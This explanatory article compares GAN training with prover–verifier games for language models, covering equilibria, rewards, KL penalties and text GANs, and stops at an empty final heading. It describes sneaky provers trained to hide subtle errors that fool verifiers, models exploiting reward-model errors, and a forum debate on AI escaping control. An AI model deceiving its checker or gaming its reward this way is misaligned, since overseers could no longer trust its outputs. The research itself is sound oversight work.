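# What GAN training teaches about training language-model provers against verifiers

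## What are GANs and prover–verifier games?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained in competition with each other. The generator produces artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or came from the generator. A prover–verifier game applies a similar arrangement to reasoning. A language model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a second, usually weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In both cases, the generator or prover is trained using the scores its outputs receive, and the discriminator or verifier is trained on those outputs.

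GANs were introduced in 2014 and for several years produced the most realistic artificial images. Diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step, have since replaced them for most image generation, but research on GANs produced a detailed literature on how adversarial training goes wrong. Experiments with language-model provers and verifiers are newer and far fewer. How much of the GAN research applies to them depends on the details of the two training procedures.

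### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In this analogy, competition drives both sides to improve until the fake notes pass for real ones.

The generator G takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into a sample, G(z). Different random numbers give different samples, so the network as a whole defines a probability distribution over images. The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns one number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Both networks train on a single quantity:

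min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real samples in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term is high when D gives real samples values near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated samples values near 0. Training the discriminator raises the sum. The generator affects only the second term, and training it lowers that term by pushing D(G(z)) towards 1. This is a minimax game, in which one player minimises what the other maximises.

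Training alternates between the two networks. In one step, the training program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, then adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise the objective. In the next, it draws new random inputs, holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's weights slightly to lower the objective. The generator never receives a real image and is corrected only through the discriminator. Because D is a smooth function of the pixels, the program can calculate how each pixel should change to raise D's score and, from that, how to change the generator's weights.

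Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for k discriminator steps per generator step and used k = 1, which takes the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion every time would have taken too much computation and led to overfitting on a finite dataset. In practice, they also trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor samples with near certainty, which makes the original loss almost flat. If D gives a sample a probability of 0.01, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, has a magnitude of 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the new one. The change does not move the game's fixed point.

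What does a perfect discriminator look like? Suppose the generator stays fixed, and consider one possible sample x, with probability density p_data(x) under the real data and p_gen(x) under the generator. The best value of D at that point maximises p_data(x) log D + p_gen(x) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If the real data has density 0.6 at some point and the generator has density 0.2, the optimal discriminator returns 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This is the fraction of samples at that point that would be real in an even mixture of real and generated samples. A value above 0.5 means the generator produces too few samples there, and a value below 0.5 means it produces too many. If both densities are 0.4, the value is 0.5 and the discriminator can do no better than guess at random.

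If the discriminator is optimal, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly. Neither network can then gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this equilibrium if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Real training instead adjusts the weights of a network of limited size, and they acknowledged that their proof does not cover this case.

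### Measuring the distance between generated and real images

Neither network's loss tells a researcher how good the images are, since each loss depends on an opponent that keeps changing. The usual outside measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed the real training images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, an existing image-classification network, and recorded the activity of one of its late layers as a list of features for each image. FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features:

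FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^(1/2))

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, m_w and C_w are those for the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, means of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 give 4 + 1 = 5. The standard deviation term matters because a generator that repeatedly makes one convincing image can match the mean and still have far too little spread.

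Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as more noise, blur or black rectangles are added to images of faces. On the same set of celebrity faces, giving the two networks separate learning rates lowered one GAN's FID from 21.4 to 12.5. However, FID compares only the means and covariances of features that a classifier learned from one collection of photographs, ImageNet. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) still used FID as their primary metric, but they added a version with an untrained feature network, citing growing criticism of this bias. Their change to GAN training improved FID modestly on a dataset of faces, from 3.90 to 3.15, while the version with untrained features fell from 79.3 to 14.1, so the size of an improvement seems to depend a good deal on which features are compared.

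### From interactive proofs to prover–verifier games

The second game comes from computational complexity theory. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea of an interactive proof in 1985. A trustworthy verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover to settle a yes-or-no question that the verifier could not settle alone. The system must be complete, meaning that if the true answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier of it. It must also be sound, meaning that if the true answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier that it is yes, whatever strategy the prover uses.

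*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows for some error in both conditions. Completeness requires the verifier to accept a true statement with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it interacts with the intended prover. Soundness requires it to reject a false statement with probability at least 1 − ε_s against any prover. The sum of ε_c and ε_s must be less than one, which rules out a verifier that ignores the messages and tosses a coin, since each of its errors is one half. Soundness is much harder to test than completeness, because a single good prover establishes completeness, while soundness must hold against every possible prover.

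In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use neural networks as both prover and verifier. The verifier has to learn its own procedure for checking proofs. Its loss falls when it gives the correct answer, while the prover's loss falls when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their objectives therefore agree when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

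In one of Anil and colleagues' test problems, each input is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and the verifier has to find the plus's colour while looking at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send coordinates as its proof. When the grid contained a plus of the colour the prover was arguing for, it sent the plus's location, and the verifier looked there and accepted. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most similar, and the verifier looked there and rejected it. They also proved that the order in which the players commit to their strategies determines whether an equilibrium guarantees a sound protocol.

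### The training loop with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to large language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A short program labels each solution correct or incorrect by comparing only its final answer with the stored one, without anyone reading the solution. A solution that reaches 45 through a faulty step is therefore labelled correct.

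The team added 100,000 synthetic problems to the dataset and split it randomly into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier. The two models therefore never train on the same problem. Training proceeds in rounds, each with two phases.

The verifier is trained first. For each problem in its half, the prover supplies several solutions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. For a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the predicted probability that the correct one ranks higher is σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)), where σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability is 0.88 if the correct solution scores two points higher, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0.12 if the correct solution scores two points lower. Training raises this probability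 across all pairs. Adding the same constant to every score for a problem would not change the ranking, so a small extra term keeps scores close to zero.

The second phase freezes the verifier and trains the prover against it on the other half of the problems. A single language model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover is told to explain the solution in detail. The sneaky prover is also told to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point it out. Both earn reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. In OpenAI's example from the first round, the sneaky solution goes through the ages of Aliya and Shawna correctly, then multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36.

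The reward that worked best compares solutions within a batch. The prover writes several solutions to one problem in one role, and the verifier scores each one. If a solution scores above the batch average, its reward is the difference when its correctness fits the role, and minus the difference when it does not. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the helpful prover's four solutions score 3, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 1. The first gets 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The other three get −1 even if they are correct. This reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of being right, which departs from the theory behind the game. Kirchner and colleagues adopted it because training converged better. They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives a solution the verifier's score if its correctness fits the role and −2 otherwise.

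A GAN generator learns by calculating how small changes in its output would change the discriminator's score. A prover cannot learn from its rewards this way, because a language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list, and there are no small steps between one token and another. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished text. The model writes several solutions, each receives a reward, and training makes the tokens in the better-rewarded solutions more probable and those in the others less probable. Kirchner and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model.

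Reinforcement learning against a learned score has a well-known weakness. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, a model that maximises the score alone "may exploit reward-model errors". The common remedy is the KL penalty, where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

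The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used such a penalty while training a language model against a learned model of human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition that the starting model has a style worth staying close to.

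In practice the program estimates the penalty token by token from the difference in log-probabilities. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.8, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that token is about 0.14, and a hundred tokens with the same shift would add up to a penalty of about 14, enough to outweigh most rewards. At β = 0.001 the penalty for the same hundred tokens is about 0.14. Kirchner and colleagues applied only a small penalty for moving away from the prover's starting point. A KL penalty discourages the prover from moving far from that point to find the verifier's errors, but it doesn't correct those errors.

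The rounds are meant to correct errors. After the prover phase, the team adds the newly trained prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, alongside solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so new ones replace some of the old. Both models then restart from their original weights, and only the mixture of solutions carries over. Solutions that use a trick that convinced one verifier thus appear in the next verifier's training data, labeled "incorrect". According to OpenAI, the trick then stops working and the sneaky prover has to find a different one, until it can no longer produce convincing wrong solutions. Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and people working under time limits judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately.

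### Completeness and soundness for language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the two conditions of interactive proofs to this setting. Completeness requires that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and that the verifier accepts them. Soundness requires that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model class. Soundness is restricted to one class because the practical question is whether one can trust a system of a given size and architecture, trained with given algorithms.

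No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the experiments measure how closely each is met. Suppose the helpful prover solves 80 problems out of 100 and the verifier accepts 72 of those 80 solutions. The prover's pass rate is 80 per cent and the verifier's recall is 90 per cent, which together measure completeness. If the sneaky prover then writes 100 wrong solutions and the verifier accepts five, the false positive rate is 5 per cent. This measures soundness only against that sneaky prover with that amount of training, and a longer search might find more wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

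Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes correctness with checkability. A model may fail some problems and still give checkable proofs for the ones it solves. Their definition requires only that the verifier accepts whenever the prover's answer is correct. They therefore divided the work between a solver, which they trained for correct answers and then froze, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. With small open models, the solver answered 57.0 per cent of test problems correctly and the translator 56.9 per cent, against 22.3 per cent for a single prover trained much as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs. The new definition may not account for the whole gap, because the single prover, as Kim and Lee point out, also had no chance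 to reason before writing its proof.

### Why GANs look like a precedent

GANs and prover–verifier games both train a producer against a judge that is also learning. A fixed judge keeps making the same errors, and a producer trained against it for long enough is likely to find some of them. Retraining the judge on the producer's latest output removes some of those errors but also changes the producer's objective. GAN researchers worked on this problem for years before anyone tried this kind of training with language models.

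Anil and colleagues trained their provers and verifiers with alternating updates, as in GANs, making five verifier updates for every prover update in their simplest task. They suspected that advances in GAN optimisation could help, but left the question to later work. The language-model literature has since borrowed from GANs more directly. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) traces two methods back to GANs. In one, a language model learns to imitate a stronger one by training against a discriminator. In the other, a model that composes theorems and a model that proves them are set against each other in an adversarial loop.

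Joint training can also cause failures that arise from the interaction between the two models. *V₁* (2026), which trains a solver and a verifier together, describes one called the "empty solution loop". If the verifier is trained on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the solver may drift towards empty or trivially wrong output. The verifier easily recognises such output and gets a high reward for doing so. To avoid this, *V₁* trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution.

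## Where do the two games match, and where do they differ?

In both games, one network produces outputs and another judges them, and each network's training depends on what the other currently does. The games differ in what the judge learns to recognise, and several other differences follow from this one.

### Origin and correctness

A discriminator learns to tell whether a sample came from the dataset or the generator. Goodfellow (2014) describes the generator as learning by trying to fool the discriminator into classifying its samples as real data, which turns image modelling into a yes-or-no classification problem. The training program can label every image automatically because it took one batch from the dataset and the other from the generator, so nobody has to judge whether an image is any good.

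A verifier learns to judge whether a solution is correct. Knowing which prover wrote the solution isn't enough to label it, because a helpful prover makes mistakes and a sneaky one sometimes gets the answer right by accident, so training needs an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues had answers for every problem, which they describe as the easier case, and left problems with few or no known answers to later work.

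Identical outputs can have different labels in a GAN, but not in the prover-verifier game. If a generator produces an exact copy of a photograph in the dataset, the copy is labeled "generated" and the photograph "real", so no discriminator can classify both correctly. If a helpful and a sneaky prover write the same solution word for word, both copies get the same label, because correctness depends only on the problem and the solution. Every input to a verifier therefore has a correct label, while a discriminator can at best give the probability that its input is real.

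The ideal end points therefore differ. Once a generator reproduces the data distribution, the best discriminator returns 0.5 for every image, and its average loss is log 2, or about 0.69, the same as for guessing. An ideal verifier gives every correct solution a score of 1 and every incorrect one a score of 0, for a loss of zero, and it stays useful after training as a checker of new solutions. A verifier that returned 0.5 for everything would have failed. Falling accuracy in the judge can thus be a sign of progress in a GAN, but it is a bad sign in a prover–verifier game. High accuracy doesn't prove success either, because, as Anil and colleagues warn, a verifier may have learned the prover's "tell", a feature of its messages that happens to go with one label, without checking anything.

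### Shared and opposed aims

In the original GAN game, the two networks have entirely opposed aims, but a prover–verifier game is only partly adversarial. When the helpful prover writes a correct solution, both it and the verifier do best if the solution scores 1. The verifier and the sneaky prover have opposed interests when the sneaky prover writes an incorrect solution.

Kirchner and colleagues' theory places two conditions on the prover's reward. Any solution whose correctness fits the prover's role must earn more than any solution whose correctness does not, and among those that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more. The first condition matters most once the verifier is good. A sneaky prover facing a verifier that rejects every wrong solution could get higher scores by writing correct ones, but its reward would fall. It therefore keeps writing wrong solutions, and the verifier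 keeps training on them. A GAN has nothing to keep bad samples in the discriminator's training data, so they disappear as the generator improves.

Training still needs the adversarial part. Anil and colleagues also trained verifiers with provers that always shared the verifiers' aim. These verifiers accepted every false claim once a prover learned to exploit them.

### Gradients, scores and starting weights

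For a 64 by 64 colour image, the gradient that a generator receives through the discriminator has 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A language-model prover receives a single score for a whole solution, because gradients cannot pass through its sampled tokens. This difference probably affects how the generator finds errors in the discriminator and how the prover finds errors in the verifier. The gradient can move the generator towards an error that no generated image has yet exploited, but the prover has to write a solution containing a trick that fools the verifier before the reward can make that trick more common.

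Provers can face a rough counterpart of the generator's early problem, a loss so flat that it gives little direction. Under the reward that Kirchner and colleagues preferred, any solution that does not score above the batch average earns −1, whether or not its correctness fits the prover's role. If the verifier gives every solution in a batch the same score, all of them earn −1 and the reward does not distinguish between them.

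A prover can sometimes learn from gradients even when its messages are discrete. In one of Anil and colleagues' experiments, the prover chose one of 16 tokens and learned from gradients using the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. With this method, the prover sends the verifier a single token, but the program computes the gradient as if the prover had sent a smooth blend of all 16. This is much easier for a one-token message than for a solution of several hundred tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it.

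The two games also start very differently. GAN training usually begins with random weights in both networks, so the first images are noise. Kirchner and colleagues began with two models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, which they had lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text, including human-written proofs. A few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get readable solutions for training the first verifier.

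Anil and colleagues' small networks fall somewhere in between. They began with random weights, but before the game the team briefly trained the prover to solve the problem alone, so that its first messages would have some connection with the right answer. A verifier that receives only meaningless messages learns to ignore them. In the coloured-grid task, this early training took 100 updates and brought the prover to about 80 per cent accuracy. Training the prover until it stopped improving made the later results worse. Early training is less necessary for language models, because prover and verifier already share a language in which people write proofs.

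### Who commits first?

Anil and colleagues analysed what the players' incentives lead to if each finds its best strategy. A strategy here means a network's weights, and so a rule for responding to every possible problem. Write p for the prover's strategy, v for the verifier's, and L_p and L_v for their losses. A pair (p\*, v\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

p\* minimises L_p(p, v\*) and v\* minimises L_v(p\*, v)

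Each player takes the other's strategy as fixed and finds nothing better. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other follows. If the verifier leads,

v\* minimises L_v(p\*(v), v)

where p\*(v) is the prover's best response to v. The leader does not take the follower's strategy as fixed. It compares its options by what each would be worth after the follower had adjusted.

The result also depends on when the players learn the instance, which is what Anil and colleagues call the problem and its labels. If both players choose at the same time, the instance can be revealed before or after they choose, which gives two orderings. If they choose in turn, either can go first, and the instance can be revealed before, between or after their choices, which gives six more.

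For each ordering, Anil and colleagues asked whether every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium (necessity) and whether every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol (sufficiency).

| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
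| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, both players at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Only two orderings pass both tests. In both, the verifier commits first and the instance comes later.

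### The binary erasure channel game

Anil and colleagues illustrate these results with a game small enough to solve by hand. It is named after the binary erasure channel, a model in communications engineering in which a bit either arrives intact or gets lost. The prover receives an input x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and sends one token. The verifier receives only the token and has to predict x. The prover's goal is always to get the verifier to answer "1".

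The prover cannot send token 1 when x is 0, or token 0 when x is 1. It can send token 2 in either case. Token 1 therefore proves that x is 1, while token 2 proves nothing. (The full game has several tokens like token 2, but this doesn't change the argument.) In the ideal protocol, the prover sends token 1 whenever x is 1, and the verifier answers "1" only when it receives that token.

The trivial verifier appears when the verifier sees the instance before choosing its strategy. It can then adopt the rule "always answer 1" if x is 1, or "always answer 0" if x is 0, without checking anything. Either way its loss on that input is zero, so it gains nothing by using the prover's output. A verifier that had memorised the answers to its training problems would be roughly equivalent in practice.

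Flood-the-zone appears when the prover commits first and the verifier then adapts, before either sees x. The prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier gives to "1", averaged over the two inputs. Suppose the prover commits to sending x itself. The verifier learns to read the messages and is always right. When x is 1, the prover's loss is 0, but when x is 0 the verifier gives "1" a probability of zero and the prover's loss is infinite. Now suppose the prover commits to sending token 2 every time. The verifier has nothing to go on and gives each answer a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is

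½ × (−log₂ 0.5) + ½ × (−log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit

So the prover does better by making its messages worthless. This would be true even if the loss from honest messages were finite. If the verifier kept a 1 per cent chance of error on each input, that loss would still be about 3.3 bits. But the result does depend on the logarithm. If the loss simply counted rejections, flooding and honest messages would tie, because the verifier answers "1" half the time on average with either strategy. Flooding replaces a certain rejection and a certain acceptance with two even chances, and a logarithmic loss penalises the certain rejection heavily.

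Flooding makes the verifier output 0.5 on every input, as the discriminator does at the end of ideal GAN training. The order of play is similar too. Anil and colleagues class the GAN's end point as a Nash equilibrium, but the GAN objective, "min over G, max over D", can also be read as a game in which the generator commits first and the discriminator gives its best response. This order suits a GAN because the generator is meant to produce samples that the discriminator can't distinguish from real data, but in a prover–verifier game it rewards the prover for sending messages that contain no information about the answer.

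The coordination problem arises when both players choose at once. Suppose the prover always sends token 2 and the verifier gives "1" a probability of one half whatever it receives. The prover can't gain by sending token 1, because the verifier would respond in the same way, and the verifier can't gain by trusting token 1, because it never arrives. These strategies form a useless Nash equilibrium. The ideal protocol is also a Nash equilibrium. With the verifier's rule fixed, an honest prover already gets "1" whenever x is 1, and no permitted message would get it "1" when x is 0.

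If the verifier leads, the useless equilibrium disappears. A verifier that ignores the messages has a loss of 1 bit. If it commits to accepting only token 1, the prover's best response is to send token 1 whenever it can, and the verifier's loss falls to zero. The same reasoning applies to any problem with a sound and complete protocol, because a verifier using any other rule would make errors and could reduce its loss by switching to that protocol.

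Anil and colleagues trained their networks for the simultaneous version anyway, because working out how a follower will respond to each change in the leader takes a lot of computation. Every equilibrium with the verifier leading is also a Nash equilibrium, so they could look for a Nash equilibrium and then test the verifier with further attacks. They also proved that in the erasure game, under suitable conditions, gradient training reaches the ideal protocol when both players choose at once but ends in flooding when the prover leads.

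### What the theory assumes about language models

Kirchner and colleagues model their training loop, in which the prover responds to a frozen verifier, on the game in which the verifier leads. The theoretical case for this is their Theorem 1, which states that if the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness.

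The equilibrium result depends heavily on its assumption about provers. If every mapping from problems to solutions is available, a sneaky prover can choose its solution to each problem separately, so it can raise its reward by exploiting a single verifier error on one problem. A language model uses the same weights for all problems, so a change that exploits an error on one problem alters its solutions to others and may lose more reward than it gains. The best available sneaky prover could therefore leave some of the verifier's errors unexploited. Those errors would add nothing to the verifier's loss, and the equilibrium would not be fully sound. Completeness has a similar difficulty, since it requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and real models don't.

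Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and cover only some of the possible mappings, so their experiments do not match the theorem exactly. They also have no guarantee that training finds such an equilibrium efficiently. The theorem therefore gives a reason for letting the verifier lead, but no guarantee about any particular verifier that training produces.

Hammond and Adam-Day found a further weakness in Anil and colleagues' original result, whose proof assumes that a protocol with no soundness error exists. In complexity theory, interactive proofs get much of their power from allowing a small chance of error. Without it, they cover only problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a verifier can check directly. Once Hammond and Adam-Day allowed errors, being an equilibrium was neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

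The counterexample has four possible inputs, two true statements and two false ones. In one protocol, the verifier accepts both true statements every time and accepts a particular false one with probability 3/8. The prover can raise that probability to 5/8 by sending a different message, so the protocol is not an equilibrium. It is still valid by the usual definition because its two error rates add up to less than one. An equilibrium can also fail to be a valid proof system, because the verifier's loss is averaged over inputs. If one true statement is far more common than the other inputs, the verifier can keep its average loss low by accepting nearly everything.

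Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to replace average losses with worst-case ones. The verifier's loss becomes its highest error rate on any true statement plus its highest error rate on any false one. Their version of the game also lets the verifier ask questions over several turns. In it, the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria with the verifier leading. Training for the worst case is difficult. They suggest adding a third player that searches for the problems on which the verifier does worst, though their own experiments used simpler methods. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier minimises an average loss, so rare kinds of error can persist because they add little to it.

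### Separating the answer from the proof

In the ordinary game, the helpful prover has to both find the right answer and write a solution that the verifier can check. According to Kim and Lee, Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In Kim and Lee's decoupled game, the players are the verifier and the translator, not the frozen solver. The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky one.

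The faithful translator's solution has to end with the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator has to argue for a wrong answer, so Kim and Lee give it the true answer to avoid. Otherwise it would have to solve the problem first, and its failures might reflect weak mathematics more than a strong verifier.

Kim and Lee proved a theorem similar to Kirchner and colleagues'. At an equilibrium where the verifier leads, the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound, and any combination with these properties is an equilibrium. The theorem holds even if the solver is wrong on some problems, which removes one unrealistic requirement. When the solver is wrong, both translators argue for false answers, and a sound verifier rejects both.

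The reward used in training differs from the theoretical one when the solver's answer is wrong. In the theory, a faithful translator always gets a higher reward for a higher verifier score. In training, a faithful solution that scores above the batch average receives the negative of its margin over that average, and one that scores below it receives a flat −2. The translator therefore does best with a score just above average, which discourages very persuasive arguments for wrong answers but doesn't reward clearly admitting that something is wrong.

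The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8 per cent of 1,024 test problems, which the design nearly guarantees because the translator only has to copy the answer. It is less clear whether its solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but they didn't test them on people.

Neither theorem guarantees that the prover's reasoning will be readable, even if the verifier is sound. Kim and Lee's proof uses the fact that a perfect classifier would have zero loss. One such classifier solves each problem itself, compares the final answers and ignores the reasoning. It would be complete and sound, but the prover could write anything before the final answer. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of the game rules out such a classifier by requiring that the prover can solve the problem alone and the verifier cannot. GANs don't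 need this difference in ability between the two networks.

### A disagreement about joint training

In 2022, Barak and Edelman published a LessWrong essay questioning some of the assumptions behind fears that AI systems will escape human control. In the comments, Barak described a company where one system writes code, another looks for bugs, and the two are trained against each other. If developers trained them jointly, "like in GANs", he wrote, they would have to keep the pair from collapsing into an undesirable equilibrium, but he called this "well understood".

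A critic of the essay disagreed, expecting collapse in such systems to work very differently from collapse in GANs. The critic thought it would depend on how developers divided the tasks and how well people could evaluate one AI system with help from another that questioned and tested it. The critic added that even GANs were not that well understood. Barak replied that he had meant only that researchers knew the problem existed, not that they knew how to solve it.

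The pseudonymous writer gwern objected to both descriptions. He thought, based on BigGAN, a large image GAN from 2018, that scale might remove much of the trouble. BigGAN's lead developer, Andrew Brock, had attributed missing kinds of output to a lack of variety within each training batch. Gwern wanted evidence against both possibilities before anyone called the problem understood or unsolved. Still, in a comment on another forum post, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, he listed findings which suggest that "we don't really understand what GANs do or why they work".

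Barak's example of the danger was a language model trained against a learned predictor of human ratings. The model's human ratings improve at first, but with enough training they get worse while the predicted ratings continue to rise. A predictor that is accurate on ordinary outputs can be wrong on extreme ones, and optimisation moves the model towards the extremes. He concluded that he would rather give a code writer and a bug finder each a concrete, measurable goal than simply set them against each other in a zero-sum game.

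A researcher who had co-written a study of this effect then questioned whether it had much to do with GANs. The predictor in that study had trained only on the original model's outputs, while a GAN discriminator keeps training on the generator's new outputs, so he expected the effect to be weaker in a GAN. He also thought mode collapse was largely a separate problem.

Nobody in the exchange had results from language models trained this way, and the critic's doubts seem reasonable given the differences in labels, incentives and order of play. The co-author's distinction is probably the most useful for prover–verifier games, because Kirchner and colleagues' training loop includes both cases. Within a round, the prover trains against a frozen verifier, as in the study of predicted ratings. Between rounds, a new verifier trains on the prover's latest solutions, as a discriminator would.

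## What happened when language models were trained against discriminators?

Since 2016, several teams have trained text generators against discriminators, keeping the GAN's "real or generated" label and changing only the medium, from images to text. Prover–verifier games change the label as well, so these experiments are a more direct test of whether findings about image GANs carry over to text. The early text GANs mostly did worse than ordinary language-model training. Experiments with large pretrained models have gone much better since late 2025, but they changed several things at once.

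### Why text was harder than images

A discriminator's gradient cannot pass through sampled tokens, so training a text generator runs into the same obstacle as training a prover. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to get around it. It also had to deal with the fact that the discriminator scores a finished sequence, while training the generator requires feedback on the individual choices along the way.

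SeqGAN treats writing as a series of decisions, one per token. The reward is the discriminator's probability that the finished sequence is real. To value a token in the middle of a sequence, SeqGAN has the generator complete the sequence several times and averages the discriminator's scores. It then trains the generator to make high-value tokens more likely, using policy gradient, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes Kirchner and colleagues' algorithm.

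Yu and colleagues gave SeqGAN's generator ordinary likelihood training, which raises the probability of each next token in real text, before training it against a discriminator. They tested it on artificial data from a second network with random weights, because that network could score any new sequence exactly. Likelihood training alone scored 9.038 and SeqGAN scored 8.736, where lower is better. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether people or machines had written each of 60 poems. The experts attributed 60 per cent of the real poems to people, compared with 54 per cent of SeqGAN's and 42 per cent of those from likelihood training.

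### Quality at the cost of variety

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues objected in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) that such scores measure quality but not variety. On the artificial data, a generator that repeated one very probable sequence would score extremely well. A likelihood-trained model can also trade variety for quality after training if the user lowers its temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5.

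At temperature 0.4, the likelihood model scored 5.50 on the artificial data, where lower is better, compared with 8.74 for SeqGAN and 6.91 for the best GAN tested. At 0.001 it scored 4.58 by producing practically the same sequence every time. SeqGAN's advantage on this test was therefore smaller than the gain from lowering the likelihood model's temperature.

Caccia and colleagues then sampled from the models at many temperatures and compared both quality and variety. Likelihood training did better than the GANs across the whole range. On news text, for example, they measured quality by how many of a model's short word sequences also occur in real articles, and repetition by how many recur across the model's own sentences. LeakGAN, which had the highest quality of five published GANs, scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for repetition. The likelihood-trained model at temperature 0.8 was better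 on both, scoring 0.32 and 0.41.

If anything, the comparison favoured the GANs. The team combined the best features of earlier GANs into its own and tried 300 configurations of it, but only a sixth as many of the likelihood model. The best GANs had low learning rates and had been trained on likelihood for a long time first, so adversarial training probably changed them little. The generator's probabilities became much less spread out when adversarial training started.

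Many text GANs were meant to fix exposure bias. A likelihood-trained model is trained only to continue real text but has to continue its own text when it generates, so its errors can build up. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training on discrete tokens.

### Training from scratch

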